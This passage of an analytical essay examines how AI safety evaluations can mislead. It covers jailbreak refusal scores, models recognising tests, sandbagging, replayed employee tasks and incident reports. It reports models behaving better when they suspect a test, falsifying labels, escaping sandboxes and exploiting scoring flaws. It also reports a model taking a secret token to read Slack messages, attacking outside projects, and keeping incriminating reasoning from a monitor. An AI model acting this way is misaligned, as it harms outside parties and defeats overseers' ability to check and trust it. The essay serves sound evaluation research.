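OpenAI publishes one score for both halves, which is enough to calculate a minimum for the unfamiliar half. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. Even if every failure came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would still have refused about 94.6% of that attacker's prompts. Luna refused 73.8% overall, so its minimum is only 47.6%, and its resistance to unfamiliar attacks could be much weaker than its overall score. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether it is.

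The unfamiliar attacker is still a language model instructed to jailbreak GPT models, so it may have more in common with the attackers used in training than a human criminal would. OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from its multi-turn attackers, which it also kept out of training and describes as quite different from the ones it trained on. It also wrote some behaviour tests after Astra's training ended, including the one in which a second model blocks a command, so Astra cannot have trained on them. However, Astra did train on other tasks that penalised cheating and unauthorised actions.

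Keeping a benchmark's questions out of the training data does not stop a model with web access from finding test material during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts whose answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public code sites. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

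### Hard cases and everyday use

OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard tests do not represent error rates in ordinary traffic. A 10% failure rate on difficult conversations about self-harm does not mean that one in ten of all conversations goes wrong, because most are unlike those in the test. Estimating actual harm would require knowing how often such difficult conversations occur and how the model handles the rest.

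A benchmark made of hard cases can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 100 of every million messages resemble those cases. Model A fails on 10% of these and on 0.01% of the others, which makes about 110 failures per million messages. Model B fails on 5% of the hard messages and 0.02% of the others, which makes about 205. Model B would look twice as safe on the benchmark but cause nearly twice as many failures in use. The hard cases may still deserve more weight if their failures are much more serious, but the provider has to judge that separately.

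### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. If one version detects tests more often than another, the two can get different scores even though they behave the same in real use.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs recognised as a test | 10% | 60% |
| Failures when it recognises the test | 2% | 2% |
| Failures when it does not | 20% | 20% |
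| Failures on the benchmark | 18.2% | 9.2% |

Version B of a model could fail a benchmark half as often as version A, even though both would fail 20% of the time with a real user, if version B recognised the test more often and behaved better when it did. Testing version B in more languages or harnesses would produce the same misleading score wherever it recognised the test equally often.

Experimental evidence indicates that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages into other runs.

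Versions within the same product family differ in how often they recognize a test. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, the written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 2.56% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% with GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% with Astra. The rate in the original traffic was 0.75%, but that traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than anything artificial about the replay.

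OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the three models had shown awareness of being tested. GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% fewer on all tasks, so stated suspicion does not explain the improvement. Unstated suspicion might, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested. Unstated suspicion could become harder to check for, because Astra can do far more than earlier OpenAI models without writing down any reasoning.

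Awareness of being tested is much more common in tests designed to tempt a model. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

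Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic also found that awareness of being tested affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates whether this awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

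*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to offer a chance to cheat. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. peralice calls the work tentative, and one ordinary task is weak evidence.

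These results make it harder to interpret the fall in sandbox escapes from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Suppose Mythos 5.2 would still escape in 21% of the scenarios it took to be real. Recognition could then explain the whole fall only if the model recognised at least 85% of the scenarios as tests and almost always behaved well in those. That is about twice the share recognised in Anthropic's audits, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose may be unusually easy to recognise.

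A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it would in real use, if it gets careless because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

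The worry with dangerous capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, but that does not show that it would do so unprompted.

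Writing more variants of a scenario does not help if the model recognises the original as a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from a set of Claude Haiku 4.5 tests that included scenarios about blackmail and murder. The tests were many similar versions of three basic stories, and the model often said it suspected a test in all three. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many of the other versions as tests without saying so.

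### Replaying real work

Tests based on real traffic are harder for a model to recognise as tests, and their mix of tasks is closer to what the model will handle after release. OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own employees by removing the last turn of each conversation and having the new model write it in the normal Codex harness. Another model simulated the tool responses, and a monitor graded the result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

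GPT-6 Sol's 42 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 66, came from replaying about 50,000 tasks in this way. In a separate comparison on 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 such flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The main advantage of using real tasks is that they include situations like this, which a benchmark writer might never have thought of.

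The replay is fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real run from a pair, the judge chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In an earlier OpenAI study of the method, covering about 1.3 million conversations, the typical prediction of how often a behaviour would occur after release was off by a factor of 1.5 (AI Brief, 2026). For a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000, half of the true rates would be below about 7 or above 15. GPT-5.6 Sol's 66 flags are 1.57 times GPT-6 Sol's 42, so a 1.5-fold error in only one count could almost erase the difference. Errors that affect both models equally would cancel out, which makes the comparison more reliable than either rate alone.

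Replaying old conversations with a new model has other limits. OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and few are likely to try to misuse the model, so OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its internal use. An older model wrote the earlier part of each conversation, so the replay cannot show problems that the new model would have caused before that point. Old tasks also leave out anything people will use the model for only once it is more capable.

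The monitor is also a problem because it relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. The monitor could therefore have missed misconduct in some of Astra's unflagged runs. Having people review only the actions in a random sample of those runs would help show how many.

### The case for running benchmarks anyway

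Benchmarks remain the most practical way to compare many versions of a model. A provider can send the same prompts to every model size and product surface within hours, and repeat the test after each update. The wording of the grader's instructions can distort the scores, but the provider can keep it fixed. Replaying recorded user traffic, by contrast, requires privacy protections and a simulated workspace, and expert attackers are expensive and may try different attacks each time.

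Benchmarks are especially good at detecting regressions, because a failure gives the provider a specific prompt and answer to investigate. SecureBio's screening-evasion test caught the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had stopped refusing. Even a saturated test can detect a regression. If every recent model scores 99.9% and a new one scores 95%, something has gone wrong with the new model. A provider that drops an easy test from its system card would therefore benefit from continuing to run it privately.

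OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra and found no material regressions. It then searched for new techniques, found additional jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and added defences against them. The rerun was good evidence that earlier repairs still worked, but a provider that stopped there would have missed the new jailbreaks.

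A benchmark result can support a narrow claim, such as that a new version refuses a known set of requests at least as often as the old one, but it can't establish that the model is safe in general. OpenAI similarly says that Astra's score of zero on the forbidden hacking target does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

### Other sources of evidence

Staged release lets a provider gather evidence from real users while it can still limit the damage. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and continued testing it before the wider release. It gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A stage that short can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If a fault appeared in one conversation in 100,000, there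 would be an 18% chance of it appearing in the first 20,000 conversations, and someone would still have to notice it. The first customers may also be more careful than the public.

Outside testers bring different assumptions about what could go wrong. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute both gave Astra hacking tasks in which it might exceed its permissions, but each test gave it a different opportunity to do so. Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's own test, but it did attack outside projects in the institute's simulation.

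The value of outside testing depends on access and independence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. That avoids much of the uncertainty of testing early snapshots. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Apollo had access to Astra for three days, but it could read the model's reasoning while testing at high volume on only two of those days.

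Incident reports show what models have done to real people and systems, so they are the least open to the objection that the model was only responding to a test. But some incidents begin as tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a hacking exercise in which the AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

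Such reports can change a provider's overall view of its models, as when Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk. They also lead to better tests. OpenAI wrote its test with the forbidden hacking target after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which its models tried to access information about a hacking evaluation they were taking. The AI Security Institute based its newer simulation on attacks that models had made on real open-source projects. But incident reports come after the harm and cover only what someone noticed and chose to disclose. They also rarely include a count of the uneventful runs, so they are a poor way to compare failure rates between versions.
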